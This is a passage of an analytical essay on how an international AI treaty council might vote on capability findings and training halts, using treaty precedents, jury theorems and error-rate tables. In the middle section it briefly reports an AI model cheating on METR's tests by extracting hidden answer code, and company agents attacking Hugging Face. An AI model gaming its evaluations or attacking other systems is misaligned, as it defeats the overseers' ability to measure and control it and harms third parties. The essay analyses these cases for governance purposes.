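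The council could instead vote separately on the finding and the halt, as in the compromise that Molotov's concession suggested. Members other than A would vote on the finding, which is mostly a question of evidence, and all 15 would then vote on the halt. The EU's deficit procedure originally did the reverse. Under the treaty in force in 2003, the examined state could vote on whether it had an excessive deficit, but not on the measures that followed. The Lisbon Treaty later removed its vote on the deficit too.

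Holding one vote on the evidence and another on the halt would separate judging from making policy, and A could not complain that others had imposed a halt without giving it a say. But if A and B kept vetoes in the second vote, they could accept the evidence and still block the halt, as the asbestos exporters did with the chrysotile listing. Under a two-thirds rule, they would need four other members to vote with them to block the halt, and A's vote against it would count the same as any other member's.

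## Deadlines, silence procedures and quorums

Even if A cannot vote on its own case, it can keep its developers training by delaying the decision. This works under every rule that lets training continue until a decision is made. Treaty drafters often add time limits, but these speed up a decision only if something happens when they expire.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 takes effect only once 44 named states have ratified it. According to *Unfinished Business*, a history of the talks from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, the Dutch chairman, Jaap Ramaker, proposed a deadline that could have brought the treaty into force without all 44. If some of them had not ratified after five years but 75 states had, the treaty would have entered into force 180 days later, unless one of those 75 asked for a conference to decide the matter. China, Russia, Pakistan and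 Britain rejected the idea. The final text only lets ratifying states meet after three years to discuss how to speed up ratification. They have met regularly since 1999, but the treaty still lacks nine of the 44 ratifications.

Deadlines that do have a consequence work in four ways:

| When time runs out | Example | Who gains from delay |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal passes. | WTO members adopt a panel's ruling unless they all reject it. | Supporters |
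| The proposal fails. | A test-ban inspection does not start without 30 votes in 96 hours. | Opponents |
| The required majority drops. | Intelsat's largest member needed fewer allies after 60 days. | Supporters who have the smaller majority |
| A provisional measure lapses. | Emergency compute limits in the AI drafts end after 30 days. | Opponents |

Lowering the required majority over time can discourage compromise. In 1996 Pope John Paul II allowed cardinals who had failed to elect a pope after about 33 ballots to switch from a two-thirds to a simple majority. A bare majority could then elect its candidate by waiting, and Benedict XVI restored the two-thirds rule in 2007. If the model council's threshold fell from ten votes to eight after a week, eight supporters of a finding would have little reason to negotiate with the others. Waiting would still have a drawback for them, because A's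 developers would train for another week.

### Chemical inspections and the 12-hour limit

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* article lets any member demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council (31 of its 41 members) vote to stop it within 12 hours of receiving the request. They may do so only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision. The Council may discuss the case for as long as it likes, provided it doesn't delay the inspectors.

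Under the rule, the model council would need 12 votes to stop an inspection. If B accused A, neither could vote, so 12 of the other 13 members would have to vote to stop it. If each of those 13 votes were a coin toss, the inspection would go ahead 99.8% of the time.

The automatic part ends once the inspectors have reported. The Council then reviews whether the accused state broke the treaty, and a decision needs two thirds of its members, as in the Syrian case. The negotiators therefore let evidence be collected by default but still required a vote to judge it. An AI treaty could do the same, and A and B would have less to fear from that than from a finding that stands by default.

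The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirms that no member has requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. Members have instead asked the organisation's staff for other kinds of mission, including in Syria, Ukraine and Britain.

In April 2018, the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites a week after a chemical attack in Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have demanded an inspection instead. Governments may hesitate because a request can expose their intelligence sources, invite a request against them in return, and embarrass them if inspectors find nothing. The Council can also consider charging a state for an abusive request. B might have the same worries about accusing A,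 so an AI inspectorate should be able to start an inspection without a government's request.

A quick decision also does not guarantee quick access. Once inspectors reach the country, the accused state has up to 108 hours to let them into the site. By May 2025, 51 of the OPCW's 193 members had yet to name the places where inspectors could enter the country, and 20 had given it no usable information about visas.

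### Nuclear test inspections and the 96-hour limit

An inspection of a suspected nuclear test has the opposite default. Under the text in the Centre for International Law's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996), it goes ahead only if at least 30 of the Executive Council's 51 members vote yes within 96 hours of the request. Otherwise preparations stop and the request fails. The state requesting the inspection and the state accused of the test may speak but not vote.

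The default changes again once the inspectors are at work:

| Decision | Votes needed | If the Council does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Start the inspection | 30 to approve | It does not start. |
| Continue after the progress report, due within 25 days of approval | 26 to stop it | It continues. |
| Drill for evidence | 26 to approve | There is no drilling. |
| Extend the inspection beyond 60 days | 26 to approve | It ends on schedule. |
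| End early, if the inspectors recommend it | 34 to reject the recommendation | It ends. |

The Council has 72 hours for each decision after the first. Members must therefore agree to each more intrusive step, but a state that failed to prevent the inspection cannot end it by deadlocking the Council.

The 30-vote rule scales to nine votes on the 15-member model council. If A, the accused, and B, the accuser, could not vote, the inspection would need votes from nine of the other 13 members. In the coin-toss calculation, it would go ahead 13.3% of the time, compared with 99.8% under the chemical rule.

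The treaty saves time by running several steps at once. The Director-General tells the accused state about the request within six hours and asks for an explanation, which is due within 72 hours. Inspectors prepare while the Council deliberates and must arrive within six days of the request. This timetable has had no real test because the treaty is not in force.

### Why negotiators chose different defaults

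Negotiators of the test ban distinguished between a "red light" rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless the Council stops it, and a "green light" rule, under which it needs the Council's approval. According to UNIDIR, many of the negotiators had worked on the chemical treaty, and some wanted to repeat its rule while others wanted to reverse it in the new one.

The United States pressed for fast access and an easy decision. France and Britain were also concerned about speed, because aftershocks fade and short-lived radioactive gases disperse, but they were more willing to compromise on the vote. Pakistan replied that a state could hide a test well enough to make both kinds of evidence negligible.

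China feared espionage and interference, and wanted inspections to be a last resort. Israel worried that hostile neighbours would use them to get into its nuclear facility at Dimona. Both wanted inspections to require compulsory consultation and then a two-thirds vote in favour. Russia also wanted a two-thirds vote, within seven days. Iran proposed a red-light rule similar to the Chemical Weapons Convention's, but only for requests based on the treaty's own monitoring network.

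Ramaker's compromise was a simple majority in favour. American officials were willing to accept this, but China's ambassador, Sha Zukang, insisted that launching an inspection was a matter of substance and needed at least two thirds, or 34 votes. He later lowered his demand to three fifths. UNIDIR attributes China's position partly to fear that the United States and its allies would outnumber it on the Council. The Americans had refused to reopen the text, but they gave in because they did not want China to abandon the treaty, and the two governments settled on 30 votes. India, whose own proposals had failed, was furious that China had won a change.

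Each government therefore chose a default based on its guess about who would be inspected and who would have the votes. The United States had itself worried about intrusion during the chemical talks, where some of its officials feared that "anytime, anywhere" inspections would help spies. On an AI council, A and B could expect most of the inspections, so both might take China's position.

Australia and France suggested narrowing the gap by applying different procedures depending on where the evidence came from. The final treaty did not adopt this, but the idea suits an AI council. An inspection could go ahead automatically if it rested on the inspectorate's own tests or monitoring, but would need nine votes if it rested on B's intelligence. This would give A some protection against selective evidence from its rival.

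### The Iran deal's 24-day timetable

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran set a time limit on disputes about access to suspicious sites. If Iran and the IAEA could not agree within 14 days of the agency's request, the question went to a Joint Commission of eight members: Iran, the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the EU. The commission had seven days to decide what Iran should do, by consensus or with at least five votes. Iran then had three days to comply, so the whole process could take up to 24 days.

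The United States, the three European states and the EU together held exactly the five votes needed, so Iran could not block access even with Russian and Chinese help. If Iran defied the commission, the others could begin restoring UN sanctions. The timetable thus gave Iran a reason to settle early, but this pressure depended on the commission's membership. After the United States left the deal in 2018, the four remaining Western members could no longer reach five votes without Russia or China.

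Critics in 2015 said that 24 days was long enough to clean up a site. The Obama administration answered that uranium leaves traces for much longer. That was a good reply for work with nuclear material, but a weaker one for computer modelling or tests of ordinary explosives. Evidence about AI is more like evidence of those last two activities, since a developer can delete training records or move a copy of a model within hours. Scher and colleagues partly address this by letting their technical body demand saved copies of a model during training, before any dispute begins.

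The parties never used the full timetable. When Iran kept inspectors out of two sites for about seven months in 2020, the IAEA pursued the matter through its own board instead.

### Approval by silence

When the International Seabed Authority's legal and technical experts recommend a mining company's plan of work, the Authority's Council normally has 60 days to decide. If it reaches no decision, the plan counts as approved. Rejecting the plan takes two thirds of the members voting, including a majority in each of the Council's chambers.

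If the same rule applied to findings, the halt would be the default outcome. Suppose A and B formed one chamber of the model council and the other 13 members the second. Rejecting a finding would take ten votes, including those of both A and B, so B could keep a finding against A in force even if the other 14 members wanted to reject it. The seabed rule was written to reassure investors that politics would not hold up a sound application, and an AI treaty would use it to give governments the same reassurance about a sound warning.

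The Authority has also had a deadline whose consequence was unclear. In 2021 the Pacific state of Nauru invoked a clause that gave the Council two years to finish its mining regulations. If it failed, the Council would have to "consider and provisionally approve" applications anyway. The Council missed the deadline in July 2023, and members disagreed about whether the clause obliged them to approve an application or only to consider one. A treaty that required an AI council to "consider" a halt after 30 days would be open to the same dispute.

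NATO's silence procedure also approves proposals by default, but a single ally can block one by objecting before the deadline. In February 2003, before the invasion of Iraq, NATO's secretary-general, George Robertson, used the procedure for plans to defend Turkey. France and Belgium objected just before the deadline, with German support. Six days later, after Belgium and Germany had dropped their opposition, the allies approved the plans in NATO's Defence Planning Committee, where France had no seat.

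The deadline forced the objectors to identify themselves, but the change of committee did more to end the deadlock. On the model council, A would simply object in writing to a finding. A silence procedure could still save time on routine matters, such as approving a replacement inspector.

A silence procedure can also turn a majority body into a consensus body by accident. When the pandemic kept the UN General Assembly from meeting normally in spring 2020, it adopted resolutions by silence, so a single government's objection could stop a text that would have passed easily in an ordinary vote. An AI treaty that lets members act by silence in an emergency should therefore send any contested proposal straight to a vote.

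### The 30-day powers in the AI drafts

The 30-day emergency power in the two AI drafts covers training compute, the size of the computer clusters that inspectors monitor, and the boundaries of restricted research. The Director-General can change any of these without waiting for a vote if delay would be a security risk.

Suppose the Director-General cuts the training limit from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>23</sup> operations on 1 March, because a new method has made smaller runs dangerous. Runs between the two limits have to stop at once. If the council has not approved the change by 31 March, the old limit returns.

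The 15-member draft on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lets a majority of those present and voting keep the new limit if 24 hours of talks produce no consensus. A tie defeats the new limit. In the two-member draft by Scher and colleagues, either the United States or China can restore the old limit by doing nothing for a month, without having to give a reason.

Under the same draft, the technical body's order to pause a training run has no expiry date, so a state that wants the run to resume has to veto the order openly. This model is more useful for a capability trigger because the state that wants to continue training has to take responsibility for doing so.

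The two-member draft is less clear about whether the 30 days are guaranteed. Each state's general veto over the technical body has no exception for emergencies, and the commentary adds that rapid decisions "must survive being vetoed by any Executive Council member". One state could argue that its veto lets it cancel the new limit on the first day, while the other could argue that the specific 30-day rule overrides the general veto. The treaty should specify which rule prevails.

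Neither draft forbids the Director-General from imposing the same change again on day 31. If that were allowed, an emergency limit could last indefinitely without a vote. The 15-member council could then recall the Director-General by a two-thirds majority. In the two-member council, a recall would probably need both states' votes, so B could keep a limit in force against A's wishes by refusing to recall the Director-General. A renewal clause would have to allow for new dangers without letting the Director-General repeat a change that members had rejected.

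### How staying away can block a vote

The draft sets a quorum of ten for its 15-member body, so a vote is valid only if at least ten members attend. A quorum is meant to stop a small group from deciding for everyone, but it also lets opponents block a vote if enough of them leave.

| Supporters | Opponents | Opponents who stay away | Members present | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6 | None | 15 | Passes, 9 to 6 |
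| 9 | 6 | 6 | 9 | No valid vote |
| 9 | 6 | 5 | 10 | Passes, 9 to 1 |
| 7 | 8 | None | 15 | Fails, 7 to 8 |
| 7 | 8 | 5 | 10 | Passes, 7 to 3 |

When everyone votes, it takes eight members to defeat a proposal by simple majority, but the quorum lets six defeat it by staying away. If all opponents did this, a proposal would need ten supporters just to reach a vote, and the council's power to act would fall from 50% to 15.1%, the same as under a two-thirds rule. A boycott would be especially effective with the 30-day limit, because six governments would bring back the old training limit by staying away until 31 March.

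States have also used the tactic at the International Whaling Commission. Japan and its allies walked out of a 2011 meeting to prevent a vote on a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic. In 2022, after Japan had left the Commission, other pro-whaling members broke the quorum over the same proposal. When members finally voted in 2024, the sanctuary fell just short of the three-quarters majority it needed. The walkouts therefore delayed a decision that the opponents could probably have won anyway.

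In the last row of the table, a boycott backfires because the five absent opponents are too few to break the quorum, but their absence makes their side lose. The Soviet Union made a similar mistake in 1950. It had been boycotting the UN Security Council since January, because the Nationalist government still held China's seat, when North Korea invaded the South on 25 June. The Council called for a North Korean withdrawal that day. Two days later it recommended military help for South Korea, with exactly the seven votes it needed.

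A Soviet veto would have defeated both resolutions. The Soviet government argued that they were invalid without its agreement, but the other members treated them as valid despite its absence. Its delegate returned on 1 August and blocked further action. That November, the General Assembly gave itself the power to meet within 24 hours if a veto stopped the Council from acting, although it can only make recommendations. An AI treaty could similarly refer a stalled finding to a conference of all its members.

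When a vote requires a quorum, members can protect the default outcome by staying away. If a finding stood unless eight members rejected it, six supporters could block the vote by not attending. A treaty can prevent this by setting no quorum and requiring a fixed number of votes for a finding, such as eight, however many members attend. If the drafters want to keep a quorum, they could waive it for a second meeting held 24 hours after one that fell short.

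### Voting clocks and the pace of AI

Whether these time limits are short enough depends on how fast the systems change. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, estimated that the length of tasks leading models can complete 80% of the time was doubling about every 4.2 months. The table projects that growth over several of the time limits.

| Time limit | Growth in task length at that rate |
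|---|---|
| 12 hours (stopping a chemical inspection) | 0.3% |
| 96 hours (approving a test-ban inspection) | 2% |
| 24 days (the Iran access timetable) | 14% |
| 30 days (the AI drafts' emergency limits) | 18% |
| 60 days (the Seabed Authority's deadline) | 38% |
| One year (a WTO case with an appeal) | About 600% |

These are averages for the best models available, and a single training run can produce a much larger jump. Even so, a delay of a few days matters little, but a council that took a year to decide would be judging a system much less capable than the newest ones.

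Developers' own decisions in 2026 allowed even less time. On 7 August, OpenAI warned that it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached "critical", the highest level for cyber capabilities in its safety rules. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it restarted its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on 28 August. It classed Astra as critical on 1 September and began releasing it two days later. A council that started Iran's timetable on the day of the warning would have finished on 31 August, after the run had restarted. If it had waited for the formal classification and then taken 96 hours to vote, the release would already have begun.

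A council could meet such a schedule only if training stopped before the vote. Inspectors could order a pause as soon as a developer or a test gave warning, and the pause could continue until members voted to lift it. If the pause expired after 30 days instead, A would again only have to wait.

A deadline also starts running only when somebody notices the danger. OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). That was a week after the attack ended, longer than the test-ban treaty allows for the vote and the inspectors' journey combined.

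## False alarms and missed alarms under each rule

A council that meets every deadline can still reach the wrong answer. It raises a false alarm if it finds that a system has reached the capability trigger when the system has not, and developers stop training unnecessarily. It misses an alarm if the system has reached the trigger but the council makes no finding, so training continues. Coleman's power to act measures how often a rule lets findings pass, whether or not they are true, so estimating how often each error occurs also requires an assumption about how well the members judge the evidence.

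### Why governments could disagree in good faith

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, expresses a model's ability as a time horizon. This is the length of software task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR scored such attempts:

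| How METR scores cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR can measure reliably |

If a treaty set the trigger at 40 hours, the developer's government could point to METR's usual method and vote no. Another government could reply that a model able to break into its own test has shown the kind of skill the treaty was meant to catch. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

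Test results can be doubtful for reasons besides cheating. Lee (2026) reported in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's interval for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the test, so METR had little evidence of where its ability ended. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such tests also overstate what models can do at work, because internal data from OpenAI and Google show them managing much shorter tasks there.

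The test set-up can matter as much as the scoring. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that people can solve without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own written notes, and 99.9% when it could use OpenAI's tools for preserving its reasoning between moves. With those tools, it scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting. In July, OpenAI had complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the standard set-up understated what its models could do.

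ARC Prize publishes both scores because the standard set-up compares models from different companies on equal terms, while the other shows what a model can do with the tools its developer built for it. A capability trigger concerns what a system can do, which favours using the higher score, but a government could fairly object to comparing models tested in different ways. Many reports made that mistake when they compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard set-up (TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*).

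Anthropic's safety policy calls for stronger precautions once AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one, a threshold that came into dispute in November 2026. In August, Anthropic had put the speed-up at "less than a factor of 2". METR then spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and estimated a speed-up of about two, although it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that METR got 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures. The philosopher Toby Ord put the speed-up closer to 1.4 based on the published scores, because he treated part of their rise as a one-off gain from a larger training run.

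On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in the safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. If a treaty didn't specify which of these to judge, council members could split even if they all read the evidence correctly.

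### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 how a group can judge better than its members. Suppose that each of *n* members is right with probability *p*, that they judge independently, and that they vote sincerely, meaning that each votes for what its own evidence suggests. If *n* is odd, the probability that the majority is right is:

*P(n)* = sum of [*n*! / (*k*!(*n* − *k*)!)] × *p*<sup>*k*</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>*n* − *k*</sup> over every *k* above *n*/2

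With three members who are each right 70% of the time, all three are right in 34.3% of cases and exactly two in 44.1%, so the majority is right in 78.4%.

To see why larger groups do better, add two members to a group of *n* = 2*m* + 1. They can change the result only if the original members were one vote apart. The group loses a right answer if the right side led by one vote and both newcomers are wrong. It gains one if the wrong side led by one vote and both are right. Subtracting the losses from the gains gives:

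*P(n + 2)* − *P(n)* = [(2*m* + 1)! / (*m*!(*m* + 1)!)] × [*p*(1 − *p*)]<sup>*m* + 1</sup> × (2*p* − 1)

If each member's chance of being right, *p*, is above one half, the majority's chance of being right, *P(n)*, rises toward 100% as the group grows. If *p* is below one half, adding members makes the majority less likely to be right. A council of 15 whose members were each right 40% of the time would reach the right answer by majority only 21% of the time. Members could be wrong that often if most governments accepted the same misleading way of scoring a test.

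### Error rates in the model council

The table assumes that each of the 15 members is right 70% of the time, whether or not the system has reached the trigger. Detection is the chance of a finding when the system has reached the trigger, and the false-alarm rate is the chance of a finding when it has not. The last two columns show what happens if A and B vote no regardless of the evidence.

| Rule | Detection | False alarms | Detection if A and B always vote no | False alarms if A and B always vote no |
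|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 0.5% | Almost never | 0% | 0% |
| Nine votes, with vetoes for A and B | 45.9% | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Two thirds (10 votes) | 72.2% | 0.4% | 42.1% | 0.07% |
| Simple majority (8 votes) | 95.0% | 5.0% | 83.5% | 1.8% |
| Reversed two thirds | 99.6% | 27.8% | 98.2% | 16.5% |
| Reverse consensus | Over 99.9% | 99.5% | Over 99.9% | 99.0% |

Under consensus, the council would almost never raise a false alarm, but it would also miss nearly every real threshold crossing. Under reverse consensus, it would halt training in nearly every case the inspectorate brought, so its members would add almost nothing to the inspectorate's judgement.

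The opposition of A and B reduces detection most under rules that need many yes votes. Without their support, a simple majority still detects about five in six real cases, while the two-thirds rule detects fewer than half. Excluding both states from the vote would recover much of the loss, raising detection to 93.8% under a simple majority and 65.4% under the two-thirds rule, with false alarm rates of 6.2% and 0.4% respectively.

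Under the reversed two-thirds rule, the no votes of A and B cut false alarms from 27.8% to 16.5%. They hardly affect detection, because rejecting a finding still takes no votes from eight of the other 13 members. The rule therefore works well with two members that always oppose findings, but it would perform worse with two that always support them.

False alarms also add up over time. If the council judged ten models that had not reached the trigger, each on fresh evidence, it would raise at least one false alarm 40% of the time under a simple majority and 3.6% under the two-thirds rule. A missed alarm may be easier to correct if inspectors can gather new evidence before the danger appears. With two separate votes under the two-thirds rule, the council would detect a real case 92% of the time, but a second vote on the same report would help much less.

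### How the cost of each error sets the threshold

No threshold reduces both errors at once, so the best one depends on how much each costs. Let *M* be the cost of a missed alarm, *F* the cost of a false alarm, and *o* the odds, before the vote, that the system has reached the trigger. If *k* of *n* members vote yes, each no vote cancels a yes vote of equal reliability, which leaves 2*k* − *n* yes votes. Each of these multiplies the odds by *p*/(1 − *p*), or 7/3 when *p* is 0.7. A halt is then worth imposing when:

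*o* × (7/3)<sup>2*k* − *n*</sup> × *M* > *F*

If the odds are even and the two errors cost the same, the answer is eight of 15 votes, a simple majority. Changing one vote from no to yes multiplies the odds by 7/3 twice, or about 5.4, so the ratio of the costs has to change by that factor to move the best threshold by one vote. At even odds, each rule is best over this range:

| Rule | Yes votes needed for a halt | When it is the best threshold |
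|---|---|---|
| Reverse consensus | 1 | A missed alarm costs 61,000 to 331,000 times as much as a false one. |
| Reversed two thirds | 6 | A missed alarm costs 13 to 69 times as much. |
| Simple majority | 8 | Neither error costs more than 2.3 times as much as the other. |
| Two thirds | 10 | A false alarm costs 13 to 69 times as much as a missed one. |
| Consensus | 15 | A false alarm costs 61,000 to 331,000 times as much. |

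In the earlier example, a halt did 265 units of harm to the 15 members in total. Suppose a system that has reached the trigger would do 200 units of harm to each member, or 3,000 in total. Missing the alarm then does 2,735 units more harm than halting, about ten times the harm of a false alarm, and the best rule requires seven votes. People who think advanced AI could kill everyone would put the ratio far higher and want to require fewer votes.

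A two-thirds rule, which requires ten votes, is easier to defend if most proposed findings are mistaken. If only one in ten is right, the rule is the best choice when a false alarm is at least about 1.4 times as bad as a missed one. If careful screening by an inspectorate raises that share to nine in ten, the rule is best only when a false alarm is at least 114 times as bad.

### When unanimity convicts the innocent

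Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998) that jurors who care only about reaching the right verdict should not always vote on their own evidence alone. A juror's vote matters only when it decides the verdict, and under unanimity that happens only if all the other jurors vote to convict. If those jurors are voting on their own evidence, their agreement is strong evidence of guilt, and a juror whose own evidence points to innocence should discount it and vote to convict too. When many jurors reason like this, a unanimous vote to convict becomes weak evidence of guilt.

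The same logic applies to the model council under consensus. Suppose a false alarm and a missed alarm are equally bad, and the system is equally likely to have reached the trigger or not. Members whose evidence favours a finding always support it, and members whose evidence points against it support it anyway with probability *s*. Each member then supports a finding with probability *g* = 0.7 + 0.3*s* if the system has reached the trigger, and *f* = 0.3 + 0.7*s* if it has not.

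In equilibrium, a member with contrary evidence gains nothing by switching its vote. The support of the other 14 multiplies the odds of a real case by (*g*/*f*)<sup>14</sup>, while the member's own evidence multiplies them by 3/7. These cancel when (*g*/*f*)<sup>14</sup> = 7/3, which gives *s* of about 0.86. The council then detects a real case with probability *g*<sup>15</sup>, or 52%, and raises a false alarm with probability *f*<sup>15</sup>, or 21%.

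Strategic voting thus raises detection under consensus well above the 0.5% in the earlier table, but consensus then produces four times as many false alarms as a simple majority. Under a simple majority, sincere voting remains the best strategy when both kinds of error are equally bad and the threshold is as likely to have been crossed as not, so the error rates stay at 5%. Under the two-thirds rule, strategic voting raises detection from 72% to 86% and false alarms from 0.4% to 5.6%. Reverse consensus mirrors consensus, so strategic voting lowers false alarms from 99.5% to 48% and raises missed alarms from almost none to 21%.

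Under unanimity, enlarging the group does not eliminate false convictions. If each member is right 70% of the time, the rate of false convictions approaches 23% as members are added. Feddersen and Pesendorfer found that under any rule requiring a fixed share of votes short of unanimity, false convictions and false acquittals both disappear in very large groups.

Their model leaves out discussion. In *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (2000), Peter Coughlan argued in reply that jurors who want much the same thing can share their evidence in a straw poll and then all vote for the verdict it supports, so unanimity does no extra harm. Governments would also talk before voting on a finding, but A and B do not want the same thing as the other members. David Austen-Smith and Feddersen showed in *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty, and Voting Rules* (2006) that when members are unsure of one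 another's aims, unanimity can make honest discussion harder than majority rule does.

### The laboratory juries

Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey tested the theory on students in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000). Each group guessed which of two jars the experimenters had chosen. One jar held seven red balls and three blue, and the other held three red and seven blue. Each student privately drew one ball from the chosen jar, so a student who guessed by its colour would be right 70% of the time, the same accuracy as in the council example. Each member earned 50 cents if the group's decision was right and 5 cents if it was wrong.

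The researchers compared groups of three and six, majority and unanimity, and votes with and without a straw poll. Under unanimity, the group chose the red jar (the equivalent of a conviction) only if everyone voted red. Without a straw poll, students who had drawn a blue ball often voted red all the same:

| Group size under unanimity | Blue-ball holders who should vote red on the theory | Blue-ball holders who did |
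|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31% | 36% |
| 6 | 65% | 48% |

Many students evidently understood that their vote would matter only if the others voted red. Those who drew a blue ball voted red more often in the larger group, as the theory requires, but the increase was too small to raise the rate of wrong convictions as Feddersen and Pesendorfer expected. Their theory predicts that the rate under unanimity will rise from 14% in a group of three to 19% in a group of six. Given how often the students with blue balls voted red, and if everyone with a red ball voted red, it would fall from about 17% to 7%. In the real decisions, too, the larger groups convicted the innocent less often.

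When groups took a straw poll, most students reported their colour honestly and then followed the result, which reduced the difference between the rules. Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv found the same with free discussion in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (2011). Their groups shared information well even when some members earned more from one verdict than from the other.

These experiments show that people can work out when their vote matters and that talking reduces the drawbacks of a strict rule. They are much weaker evidence about governments. The students knew exactly how reliable their evidence was, and a wrong verdict cost them 45 cents. Most also had no reason to prefer a wrong verdict, whereas A might lose its leading industry if the council reached the right one. Governments' advisers can work out the strategic logic, but governments also vote to please allies and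 their own publics. Votes bought with money or threats would carry no information about the AI system.

### When every member reads the same report

The error rates in the council table also depend on members judging independently, which is probably the least realistic assumption. Few governments could test a frontier model themselves, and most would rely on one inspectorate or the same few evaluators. If all 15 members followed one evaluator that was right 70% of the time, the council would detect 70% of real crossings and raise false alarms in 30% of other cases under every rule from consensus to reverse consensus.

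A mixed case is more plausible. Suppose all the members follow that evaluator half the time, and judge independently the other half:

| Rule | Detection, independent | Detection, half shared | False alarms, independent | False alarms, half shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 0.5% | 35.2% | Almost never | 15.0% |
| Two thirds | 72.2% | 71.1% | 0.4% | 15.2% |
| Simple majority | 95.0% | 82.5% | 5.0% | 17.5% |
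| Reversed two thirds | 99.6% | 84.8% | 27.8% | 28.9% |
| Reverse consensus | Over 99.9% | 85.0% | 99.5% | 64.8% |

Raising the threshold from eight votes to ten removes more than 90% of false alarms when members judge independently. When they share evidence half the time, the same change reduces false alarms only from 17.5% to 15.2% and still reduces detection by 11 percentage points. A two-thirds rule therefore gives A much less protection against a mistaken report than the jury theorem implies.

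Adding members would not help much either. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler, 1985) shows that if the correlation between any two members' judgements is *r*, then *n* members are worth about *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. In the mixed case *r* is 0.5, so 15 members are worth 1.9 independent ones, and adding more governments could never raise that above two.

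Shared evidence is already common. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that, for the public version of METR's November assessment, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than is ideal, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that researchers at both METR and Anthropic had doubts about how to read the data. If 15 governments relied on that assessment, their votes would in effect be 15 copies of METR's judgement.

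A second opinion is useful when it rests on separate work. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a risk report by Anthropic and found that it did not adequately support the company's conclusion about automated research, partly because the staff survey behind it was small and loosely worded. If five evaluators each ran their own tests, and each was right 70% of the time, a majority would be right 84% of the time, whereas any number of governments following one evaluator would be right 70% of the time. The evaluators would need different test methods as well as different staff, since five teams using the same tasks and the same rule for scoring cheating would tend to make the same mistake. They would also need a treaty right to see the developer's data and to show all of it to the council, because at present the developer decides what an evaluator may publish.

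## Vote buying, side payments and threats

A and B can try to defeat a finding by convincing other governments that the inspectors are wrong. They can also bribe or threaten those governments to vote no regardless of what they believe. The voting rule determines how many governments A and B need, and therefore roughly how much money or pressure this takes.

In the earlier example, a halt cost A and B 100 units each and the other 13 members 5 each. Suppose continued training would do 20 units of expected harm to every member. A halt would then leave A and B 80 units worse off each and every other member 15 units better off. A and B would pay up to 160 units between them to stop it. If each member they approach asks for the full 15 units it would give up, the prices are:

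| Rule | Other members A and B need to block a finding | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus, or vetoes for A and B | None | 0 |
| Two thirds of all members | 4 | 60 |
| Simple majority of all members | 6 | 90 |
| Reversed two thirds | 8 | 120 |
| Reverse consensus | 13 | 195 |

A and B can afford the side payments needed under every rule except reverse consensus, which requires them to compensate everyone who would lose from continued training. They can do that only when a halt would cost more than it is worth. Under the two-thirds rule, they pay four governments, and the other nine lose 135 units of safety without compensation.

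Under the reversed rules, an abstention no longer helps A, so A also has to buy open votes against the finding. But reverse consensus makes vote buying cheap for a state that wants a halt, because that state needs only one member to keep even a mistaken finding in force.

### Paying only for decisive votes

Dal Bó (2007) showed in *Bribing Voters* that a buyer may pay almost nothing by promising full compensation only to a member whose vote turns out to decide the result.

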